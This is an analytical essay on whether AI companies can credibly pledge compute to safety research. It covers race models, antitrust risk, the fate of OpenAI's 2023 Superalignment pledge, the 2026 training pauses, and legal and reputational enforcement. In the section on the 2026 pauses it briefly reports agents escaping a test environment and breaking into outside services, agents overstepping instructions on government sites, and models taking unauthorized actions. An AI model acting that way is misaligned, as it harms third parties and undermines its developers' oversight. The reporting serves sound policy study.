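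*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines when such a preference is enough. In the model, two companies advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A company has reason to continue as long as the percentage gain in its profits exceeds the chance of disaster over the same period. If another month would permanently raise its profits by 3% and carry a 2% chance of disaster, it continues. If the chance is 4%, it prefers to stop, provided that its rival stops too. When each company can see the other's decision immediately, neither continues past the point where the risk exceeds the gain, because a company that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too.

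If news of a stop travels too slowly, or if each company has little trust that the other would ever stop, both may race forever, which would make disaster certain. With high trust, two rational companies are unlikely to race forever. When trust is moderate, faster detection can make matters worse, because each company loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

In the example, a conditional promise can succeed where an unconditional one fails. Suppose C rises to 9 and the developer is bound to reallocate if, and for as long as, its rival does. The rival now gets 4 by reallocating and 0 by not doing so, so it reallocates, and the developer also gets 4. Binding only one company therefore solves the prisoner's dilemma in this case. But once the rival has reallocated, the developer would gain 3 by not following. The conditional promise is therefore also time-inconsistent, and is credible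 only if breaking it carries a penalty above 3.

The developer must also see what the rival is doing and respond quickly. OpenAI moved most of its Astra compute within a week, so a rival could meet the condition briefly and then reverse. If both companies promise only to follow, both can keep their promises without moving any compute. A promise to act only if every competitor does is similarly weak, since one holdout releases everyone else.

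### Attempts at joint promises in 2026

In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by 1,386 people, including Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the U.S. government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development. The statement doesn't oblige anyone to slow down or specify how companies should divide their research. Fortune called its language careful and slightly vague. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary, and wanted the labs themselves to start designing the mechanisms.

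Pachocki called for shared triggers in *An alien mind*, an essay that OpenAI published. The essay is a proposal and does not bind any company. Shared triggers could help with the problem of who goes first, because the same event would be every developer's signal to act. They would not settle how much compute each one should then move to safety.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposes three steps. Anthropic committed itself to the first, which gives outside evaluators continuing access inside the company. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third is for democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones. The last two bind nobody yet, and none of the three sets a share of labor or compute for safety research, although Amodei says companies must use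 the time they gain to advance alignment.

Karpf (2026) reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favorably to Amodei's proposal to slow the race. Karpf questioned whether the industry should police itself at all, and observed that Amodei's company was winning that race. Limits that preserve everyone's position would suit the leader best, though this doesn't show that the proposal is insincere.

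Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. The one-page document calls for internal controls on models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while Amodei called it only "a start". The accord is voluntary and contains no penalties. It also sets no limit on speed and no minimum share of research for safety, so a company could follow it in full without reallocating any research.

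A joint safety share would not necessarily slow the race either. In Gan's model, when every lab's safety share rose from 5% to 25% and capability research stayed uncapped, the labs increased capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 53.6%, compared with 4.1% when a common rule also governed capability research. Real companies need customers, so they would be unlikely to go that far.

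### Antitrust law

Companies that agree to slow down together may break US antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against their harm to competition. But they condemn a few kinds, including plain agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead argues that a court could treat a coordinated pause as one of these.

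The legal risk depends on how the commitment is designed. If each developer decides for itself under public pressure, there is no agreement and little legal risk. A formal promise to pause together is much riskier. Separate contracts between each developer and a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test could still hold back another's products. Commitments, verification and consequences for defection make a joint promise more effective, but they also help prove that an unlawful agreement exists.

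A safety motive may not be a defense under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic risks from AI. A company's lawyers would still have to consider the possibility of years of litigation and damages of three times the harm.

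Under antitrust law, a joint minimum safety share looks less like a limit on output than a pause does, since each company could still release whatever it liked. It looks more like one if the companies also agree to take the compute from capability research. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that applies the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and standard-setting, and this guidance might cover some joint safety work. A developer that binds only itself needs no agreement with its rivals. A conditional promise is legally riskier, because a public offer to slow down if others do could look like an invitation to agree.

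A lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating a slowdown, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, a request the Trump administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

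Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many would welcome guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Felstead considers a statute the cleanest solution because companies that obey a legal duty to stop are not conspiring with each other. In June 2026, however, Felstead saw no sign that Congress was about to pass one.

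## What happened to earlier promises?

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI made the promise that comes closest to a reallocation pledge. It did so without agreement from any rival, and nothing bound it to keep the promise. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team to work on superintelligence alignment, the problem of getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, would lead the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The company promised that, over four years, it would put 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" into work on this problem.

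The compute was meant largely for automated research labor. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human, then run it on vast amounts of compute. But OpenAI's four years began immediately, whereas a reallocation pledge only has to be honored at crunch time. So within months the company had to start deciding how to honor its promise, while its AI systems were still far from doing most of its research.

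### What the wording left open

The pledge covered 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but readers often missed that limit. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #14* described the team as "armed with 20% of OpenAI's compute". A year later, US senators asked OpenAI about its commitment to dedicate 20 percent "of its computing resources" to safety research. Both descriptions suggest a share that grows with the company, which would have been a much larger promise.

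The announcement gave no yearly schedule. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a person familiar with the team said there were never clear metrics for calculating the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% in each. It could also have meant 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and the rest in the fourth. To compare these readings, suppose the compute secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year. The last column gives the amount due by mid-May 2024, when OpenAI disbanded the team.

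| Schedule | Units in each year | Four-year total | Due by mid-May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 80 | about 17 |
| 5% every year | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | about 4 |
| Mostly in the fourth year | 1, 1, 1, 17 | 20 | about 1 |

On the most generous reading, OpenAI promised four times as much compute as on the other two. If most of the compute was due in the fourth year, OpenAI owed almost none of it while the team existed.

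A late schedule made some sense, since automated researchers can't use compute before they exist. But waiting also makes this kind of promise easier to keep. Suppose OpenAI's compute has tripled every year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate for its spending. By the start of the fourth year, the company could do 2,700 units of work a year, and the 17 units it still owed would be about 0.6% of that. The four years end in July 2027, so on this reading OpenAI still has time to keep its promise.

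The announcement was also unclear about who would receive the compute. It called the new team OpenAI's "chief basic research bet" but said the company expected "many teams to contribute". It also said the new team's work was in addition to existing efforts to make current models such as ChatGPT safer. The most natural reading is that any team working on aligning superintelligence could use the compute.

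### What the team received

Kahn's article, which Fortune published on May 21, 2024, relied on about half a dozen people familiar with the team. All of them said the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its compute came from a regular budget that the company reassessed every quarter. Between budgets, researchers could ask for extra capacity, known as "flex" compute, but OpenAI's leaders routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment.

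The team still did some research, and in December 2023 it published experiments in which a less powerful AI model controlled a more powerful one. One source said that the shortage of compute kept the team from pursuing more ambitious ideas.

In mid-May 2024, OpenAI announced that Sutskever was leaving, and Leike resigned two days later. He wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, who numbered about 25. At least six other safety researchers from various teams had left in the preceding months.

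Fortune's sources were anonymous, so readers cannot judge whether any of them had a grievance. But talking was risky for them, since some feared for their jobs and OpenAI's separation agreements allowed it to take back vested equity from former employees who criticized it. Altman said OpenAI had never done so. Leike confirmed the shortage in posts under his own name, but not how far the team fell below 20%. The evidence that the team received little is therefore fairly good, but it is not enough to calculate an exact share.

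OpenAI gave its own account that summer in a letter replying to the senators. It described the promise as dedicating "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured" to AI safety over several years. It wrote that the commitment "was always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and that OpenAI was still upholding it. Altman posted the same explanation online.

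This answer is compatible with Fortune's reporting, because other teams could have used the compute that Superalignment did not get. The 2023 announcement supports OpenAI's point that the promise was not to just one team. But in that announcement OpenAI promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, and in the letter it replaced this with the much broader "AI safety". If work on the safety of existing products counts, OpenAI could have met part of its promise with work it was already doing. OpenAI's explanation also did not include how much of the promised compute it had used.

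### Why the team went short

OpenAI's pledge has several features of time inconsistency. OpenAI could get much of the benefit early, because the announcement also invited machine learning researchers to apply for jobs, even if they had never worked on alignment. The pledge may have impressed insiders too. Leike said at the time that "20% of compute is not a small amount" (AIwire, *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI*, 2023). The burden came later, whenever the team and other groups wanted the same chips. OpenAI could have foreseen this conflict, because ChatGPT was already on the market when it made the pledge.

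A change in who held power could also explain the shortage. Five of Kahn's sources said that access to compute got worse after the November 2023 board crisis, in which Sutskever voted to fire Altman. Sutskever never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win compute for it. The crisis was unforeseen in July, so what followed isn't a clean example of time inconsistency. The announcement listed Leike and Sutskever as its authors, but the refusals came from other executives, who may never have shared their view of what the company owed.

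One source said the problems had existed from the beginning, well before the crisis. If so, the company may not have changed its mind. Its leaders might never have meant to keep the promise, or they might have meant to promise much less than the team believed.

The promise's vagueness could have produced the same result without bad faith. With no yearly minimum, an executive could turn down each request for compute and sincerely believe that OpenAI would make up the difference later. A penalty for breaking the promise would have done little in that case, because nobody could have shown until the four years were over that the company had broken it. A schedule and a published count of the compute used would have helped more.

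The change might even have been a justified revision. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the company would emphasize testing the models it was developing much more than theoretical approaches to making future models safe. But OpenAI never said it had revised the pledge for this reason, and in its letter to the senators it maintained the pledge still stood.

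The shortage probably had more to do with the promise's vagueness, and with the fact that the people who made it were not the people who controlled the chips, than with a sincere change of mind. Outsiders don't know what those executives intended in July 2023, so the case can't settle how often sincere developers reverse themselves. It does show that a team can be short of compute within ten months of a famous promise that named a percentage. Leaders had less reason to divert compute from safety then than they would at crunch time, though they may also have seen less immediate danger in doing so.

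### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some of their most valuable work for safety reasons. This is evidence that AI companies can slow down despite competition. But not all of the delays involved moving labor to safety, and most came after something had gone wrong.

| Developer and date of announcement | What stopped | Trigger | Duration | Related safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
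| OpenAI, August 18 | Some reinforcement learning | Break-in by its agents; Astra's possible hacking ability | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Better security and monitoring; safety workloads restored first |
| Anthropic, around September 1 | Higher-risk training environments; some security tests | Unauthorized actions by its models | Several weeks, longer for some environments | About 150 engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, starting in April |
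| OpenAI, late September | Training of its latest models | Conduct of its agents on government websites | About four weeks | Tighter security, no internet access |
| Anthropic, November 30 | Start of training for its next model; general release of new advanced models | No specific incident | At least six weeks for training; no end date for the release pause | Work on security, alignment and systems for flagging harm |

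OpenAI's August pause came after its agents escaped a test environment in July and broke into five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cited the preliminary evidence about Astra. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it announced the pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued.

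*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), TIME's account of the pause, described OpenAI as having "shifted resources towards safety". OpenAI's own post supports this but doesn't give the amount. OpenAI had to move research workloads into more secure environments before they could resume, and it prioritized safety and alignment workloads. It also estimated that its new monitoring used extra compute equal to roughly 20% of what it took to run the monitored models. That percentage is of a different total from the one in the 2023 pledge, and most of the monitoring compute is used to detect misconduct rather than to produce new safety research.

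The restrictions on Astra are the clearest example of a developer keeping a promise. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required it to slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI first published the framework in 2023, the same year as the 20% pledge. Because the framework tied a specific kind of danger to a specific response, OpenAI had much less room to delay acting. OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

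Following such a framework is still easier than keeping a reallocation pledge. The framework restricts a dangerous model but sets no rule for where the freed compute goes, so a developer could use it for other models instead of safety research. The company also writes the framework itself and has said it will change it. Anthropic has rewritten its equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

OpenAI paused again in late September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which agents searching federal government websites had gone beyond their instructions. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", which left OpenAI to judge whether it had met its own condition. It resumed about four weeks later, after tightening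 security and barring internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic disclosed its first pauses only after most of the work had resumed. Its models had taken unauthorized actions during security tests, in one case because a misconfigured test environment gave a model access to the internet. The company stopped outside security tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests. It also suspended its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and some remained closed. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* notes that Anthropic had previously seen no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its own safeguards.

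Anthropic also made the clearest transfer of labor. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and gave some of the researchers who train its models safeguard and security work. Meanwhile, product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job, which makes it harder to end a transfer early because it has become inconvenient.

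*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) dates the start of this transfer to April, three months before Anthropic disclosed the incidents, so it was not simply a response to them. The transfer also moved people, whereas a reallocation pledge mainly concerns AI labor and compute. Much of the transferred staff's new work was securing the company's systems, which can prevent harm but won't necessarily teach anyone how to align a more capable model.

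On November 30, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that the company would use the time to improve security and alignment. Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, would start in January instead of November. Amodei said the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

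Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported the same day in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause will last until the company has better internal systems for flagging harm, according to WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026). A release pause gives up some revenue, but by itself it doesn't stop a developer from using new models in its own research.

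Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, as Gangwar reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (2026). If a developer started using a new model in its research every three months, a 14-day wait would take up about 15% of that time. The rule doesn't specify how Anthropic should divide the new model's labor after the wait.

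### How much restraint the pauses show

Most of the pauses followed events that made the danger hard to ignore. These incidents probably raised D from the earlier example, the losses a developer expects to avoid through safety work, enough to justify pausing. A developer whose agent breaks into another company's computers faces legal and commercial trouble, so it would have reason to stop even if it had never promised anything. The pauses are therefore better evidence that developers respond to visible accidents than that they keep promises.

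The November delay had no such trigger, but it may not have hurt Anthropic much either. The company's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). It had made its stock market debut 11 days earlier, after raising a record $81 billion. It also faced growing criticism from people who work on AI safety, so it could hope to win back some goodwill at once. Share prices move for many reasons, but if Anthropic gained from announcing this delay, the delay does not show that it would accept one that lost it money.

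These episodes are not enough to estimate how often developers keep their promises, because they involve only two companies and outsiders mostly know what those companies chose to disclose. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, welcomed the August and September announcements but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls Anthropic's latest steps voluntary and unilateral, and hopes to formalize them over time.

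In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. In October, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. This was far from the pace Amodei recommended, but it did not break a promise, because he had not committed Anthropic to slowing down alone.

Suppose Anthropic kept up that doubled speed for a year but stopped all progress for six weeks. In the other 46 weeks, it would make 92 weeks' worth of progress at its old speed. With a speedup of only 1.1 times, the low end of METR's range, it would make about 51 weeks' worth, slightly less than in an ordinary year. The real delay should slow progress less than this, because it postpones the training of one model while other research can continue.

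## What can make a public pledge binding?

No court, regulator or trustee was in place to enforce OpenAI's 20% pledge. A developer that breaks such a promise still faces people who trusted it, employees who can quit or talk, and laws against misleading the public and investors. Each of these can reduce what the developer gains by breaking its promise. In the earlier example that gain is 2, so the combined reduction has to exceed 2 for the developer to be better off keeping its promise.

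### Reputation

Reputation can hold a developer to its word if people will trust it less after a breach and it expects to need their trust for long enough. Let G be the one-time gain from breaking the promise, v the yearly value of being trusted, and d the weight that the developer gives to next year compared with this year. A breach brings in G now and loses v in every later year, so the developer keeps its promise if

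G ≤ v × (d + d² + d³ + …) = v × d/(1 − d).

The weight d is an ordinary discount factor multiplied by the chance that the relationship will last another year. With G = 2 and v = 1, d must be at least 2/3. A developer with a discount factor of 0.95 and a 90% chance each year that the relationship will continue has d = 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. Future trust is worth about 5.9 to that developer, nearly three times what it would gain by reneging.

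The formula holds only if people who see a breach never trust the developer again. If they forgive it after one period, as in Barro and Gordon's model, the developer loses only v × d, which is less than 1 here and too little to deter a breach. People must also find out within a year. With d = 0.75, future trust is worth 3 if the punishment starts after one year, but only about 1.7 if the breach stays hidden until the third year.

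Crunch time is likely to lower d. The developer may expect a lead so large that it will no longer need anyone's goodwill, or expect to lose the race and have no business left to protect. A government could take over the industry, or a disaster could end it. If the yearly chance of the relationship surviving falls from 90% to 60%, d falls to 0.57 and future trust is worth only 1.3. The gain from reneging may rise at the same time. If v stays at 1 and G grows tenfold to 20, as it did in the earlier example when AI labor became more productive, d has to be above 0.95 for the pledge to hold.

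One good reply is that a developer that comes through crunch time will probably still need chips, electricity, permits and customers, and governments will still have courts and police. Those relationships may also become more valuable. The threshold depends only on the ratio of G to v, so if v grew tenfold too, a d of 2/3 would again be enough. Leaders also care about their own reputations. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic's filing for its public share offering lists Dario Amodei's reputation among the risks to the business. Companies list almost anything that could hurt them in these filings, so this is weak evidence of how large v is. The reply fails for a developer that expects a decisive lead, which may also be the developer with the most to gain from reneging.

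People must also care about the particular promise. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy the commitment to pause when its safeguards were not ready. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to the blog post *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Investors had valued the company at $380 billion in a funding round that closed 12 days earlier, and in late May they valued it at $965 billion, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Anthropic's revenue was growing so fast that its valuation would not have revealed a moderate penalty, and investors are not the people most likely to care about a pause. But any penalty they imposed was small compared with everything else that moved the company's value.

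### Employees

Researchers have better reasons than investors to care about a safety pledge and are better placed to notice a breach. They can threaten to resign or speak out. Forty researchers whose departures would each cause the company a loss of 0.1 can together threaten a loss of 4, twice what the company would gain by breaking the pledge.

Such threats have worked before. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the US military, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. But employees could not keep that pledge in place, and Google dropped it in February 2025.

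In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated Sam Altman, and he was back within days. This showed that staff could defeat a board, but they did not use that power to enforce the 20% pledge. Employees enforce what they collectively want, which may be the success of the company whose shares they own.

Resigning can also be expensive. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon gave up his equity to leave Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that key staff who stayed at Anthropic publicly endorsed the view that the companies may be racing toward catastrophe. Someone who resigns bears the cost alone, while everyone shares any benefit, so each employee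 would rather someone else resigned.

Employees can be time-inconsistent too. A researcher who plans to quit if the company breaks its pledge may stay when it does, because more shares are about to vest and there seems to be useful work to do inside. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic of Anthropic asked its employees whether they could state in advance what evidence would make them leave. A written answer, shared with colleagues, would make the threat to quit more credible because the employee would have to explain any change of mind.

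People who worry about AI disagree over whether employees should wait that long. In *Against SURA* (2026), named for the slogan "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", the writer Scott Alexander argues that employees have no duty to quit now. If nobody can arrange a global pause, Alexander wants the safety-minded companies to be ahead and to spend their lead on alignment research, with help from AI systems close to superintelligence. This plan depends on something very like a reallocation pledge, and Alexander says that one of its requirements is making sure the companies follow through. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that in practice the plan means accelerating because you believe your own side is good. The case for staying is much weaker if employees will have little power left when the companies are supposed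 to slow down.

That power will probably shrink. If AI systems take over three quarters of each researcher's work, the forty researchers can threaten a loss of only 1, which the company can accept. Capability researchers may have supplied much of the pressure for safety, because losing them would hurt the company most, and automating capability research would take away their leverage too.

Employees will probably keep the power to expose a breach even after AI systems can easily do their jobs, because it takes only one person who has seen the compute records. The people still supervising AI systems that do research at crunch time may know more about the company's work than any single employee does now. But a company with fewer employees can also keep its records from most of them.

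Whistleblower protection makes speaking out less risky. In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars listed companies from punishing employees who report suspected securities fraud, so Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company went public in November. The Securities and Exchange Commission also pays informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in larger cases. But these rules cover violations of securities law, and breaking a voluntary promise is often legal. An employee who reveals that safety research got 6% of compute instead of a promised 25% may have no protection unless the company also misled investors or another law applies, such as California's 2025 statute on frontier AI.

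Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and has an anonymous channel for employees to report violations of it. An internal channel is useful to leaders who want to know about a breach, but it does little if they ordered the breach themselves.

### Consumer-protection law

No general law requires companies to keep their public promises. The law mostly punishes statements that were false or misleading when the company made them, so it is poorly suited to time inconsistency, where the developer meant the promise when it made it. The developer runs a much greater legal risk if it changes its mind but still says it is keeping the promise.

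Under consumer-protection law, a statement is generally deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices, even if it doesn't describe the product itself. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the California Supreme Court ruled that the state's false-advertising laws could apply to Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The parties settled before any court decided whether the statements were false. Such laws might also cover a developer's statements about its safety research if the developer uses them to win customers.

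California is bringing a case of this kind against OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, while it was failing to follow its internal policies. The state still has to prove these allegations. They also concern OpenAI's alleged conduct at the time, which is easier to check than its intentions for crunch time.

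An attorney general can sue under California's unfair-competition law without finding an injured customer, but private plaintiffs must have lost money or property. It is hard to identify anyone who loses money when a developer moves compute away from safety research, so enforcing a pledge may fall to public officials. They have shown they are willing to sue. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), eight other states filed coordinated suits against OpenAI in October, and many of the claims resemble earlier ones against Meta.

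A plaintiff can also sue without relying on a promise. Four nonprofits did so in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which quotes warnings that leaders of five AI developers have given about their own technology. If such warnings can be used in court, as they were here, companies have a reason to say less about the dangers and to promise less.

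### Securities law

Investors can sue a company that misleads them about something important to the value of its shares. After an explosion killed 29 miners at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in 2010, shareholders sued over the company's statements about safety. A court let the suit proceed, and Massey's new owner settled for $265 million. Investors in an AI developer might have a similar case if the developer exaggerated its safety research and an accident followed.

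The law is strictest about public offerings. Buyers can sue over a false statement in the registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. They must sue within three years of the offering. A court judges the statement as of the day the document took effect, so a promise that was sincere in November 2026 does not become false if the company breaks it in 2028.

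Two legal rules also protect companies. The first covers puffery, meaning statements too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. In 2017 a federal appeals court used similar reasoning to reject a suit over Hewlett-Packard's ethics code, which its chief executive had violated, because the code expressed aspirations. The second covers forward-looking statements, including management's plans. Under a 1995 law, a listed company can't be held liable in a private suit over such a statement if it included meaningful warnings, or if the plaintiff can't prove that the company knew the statement was false. A reallocation pledge is a plan, so this rule could protect even a precise one.

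The 1995 law excludes initial public offerings, but judges had already developed a similar rule that protects companies that give specific warnings. Anthropic gave many. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that its risk factors ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's offering. A filing can also make clear what a company is not promising. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. An investor who had read the filing that way would have little basis for complaining later that the company did not slow down.

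Employees' public statements can help investors show that a filing was misleading. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the risk of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The newsletter The State of AI observed that if the company's filing underplayed the danger, one of its alignment leads would be on record contradicting it.

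Even a successful shareholder suit protects investors' money, not safety research. If a developer's share price rises when it drops its pledge, its shareholders have no losses to recover.

A developer's legal form can make a pledge slightly more binding. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). But under Delaware law only stockholders can sue to enforce this duty, and in a listed company they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest will usually win, because the law doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get.

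### Contract and charitable-trust law

Contract law suits the problem better because it can enforce a sincere promise that the promiser later regrets. But it is hard to show that a public announcement was a promise to anyone in particular. General Motors won tax breaks from a Michigan township in the 1980s while talking about the jobs its Willow Run plant would keep, then decided to move the work to Texas. A trial judge ordered it to stay. In *Charter Township of Ypsilanti v. General Motors* (1993), an appeals court reversed the order because the company had expressed hopes and expectations without promising to remain. An official who chose not to regulate an AI developer because of its pledge could have the same difficulty enforcing it.

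A clearer announcement can be binding. In the English case *Carlill v. Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), the maker of a flu remedy advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who used the product as directed and still caught the flu. The company argued that nobody should have taken the advertisement seriously. The court enforced the promise, noting the advertisement's statement that the company had deposited £1,000 at a bank to show its sincerity.

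A developer could avoid this uncertainty by writing its pledge into contracts with customers, governments or new researchers. Those parties would still struggle to prove how much money they lost from a breach, so the contract would need to give them another remedy, such as the right to cancel.

Charitable-trust law binds people who hold property for a charitable purpose. Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, sued it, arguing in part that his donations had created such a trust. In March 2025 a federal judge declined to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued, finding that Musk had not shown he was likely to win. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, had more influence, allowing the restructuring that October only after OpenAI accepted conditions, some about safety. An ordinary company's compute is not charitable property, so this law would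 help make a reallocation pledge binding only if a charity owned the compute or the developer had given it away for safety research.

### A vague pledge and a specific one

Reputation, employees and courts all work better when people can tell whether the developer has broken its promise. The LessWrong user ptd (2026) proposes a fairly specific promise in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*. The ECI, or Epoch Capabilities Index, is a score for the overall ability of AI models. The record in November was 174, set by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The proposal is what a 2024 Carnegie Endowment primer calls an if-then commitment, in which a stated capability triggers a stated response.

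The 25% comes from nuclear power, where ptd estimates that safety often makes up 20% to 30% of a plant's capital costs. The 205 comes from comparing the worst nuclear accident, which did about $700 billion of damage, with the most damaging AI attack so far, which arguably did $3 billion to $6 billion when the best public model scored 169. If danger doubles with every 5 points, as ptd assumes for simplicity, AI will match the nuclear accident at a score between 203 and 208.

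Both numbers have weak support. Building a reactor is unlike dividing research compute, and ptd concedes that the doubling rule is inaccurate. But people can enforce a promise whose number is somewhat wrong, as long as they can check whether it was kept. The table compares a typical vague pledge with one that uses ptd's two numbers and illustrative details for the rest.

| Detail | Vague pledge | Specific pledge | What would reveal a breach |
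|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "As our models become more powerful" | Any of the developer's models, released or not, scores 205 | A test score |
| Amount | "Substantial resources" | At least 25% | A lower figure |
| Total | Not stated | All research compute | Compute records |
| Period | Not stated | Every calendar month for three years | One month below 25% |
| What counts | "Safety" | A published list of activities | Work that is not on the list |
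| Reporting | Not stated | An audited figure within 30 days | A missing or late report |

The words "released or not" matter because a developer could otherwise avoid the trigger by keeping its best model inside the company. Monthly accounting stops the developer from putting the work off, which the wording of OpenAI's pledge allowed. The reporting deadline may be the most useful detail, since anyone can notice a missing report without access to the company's records.

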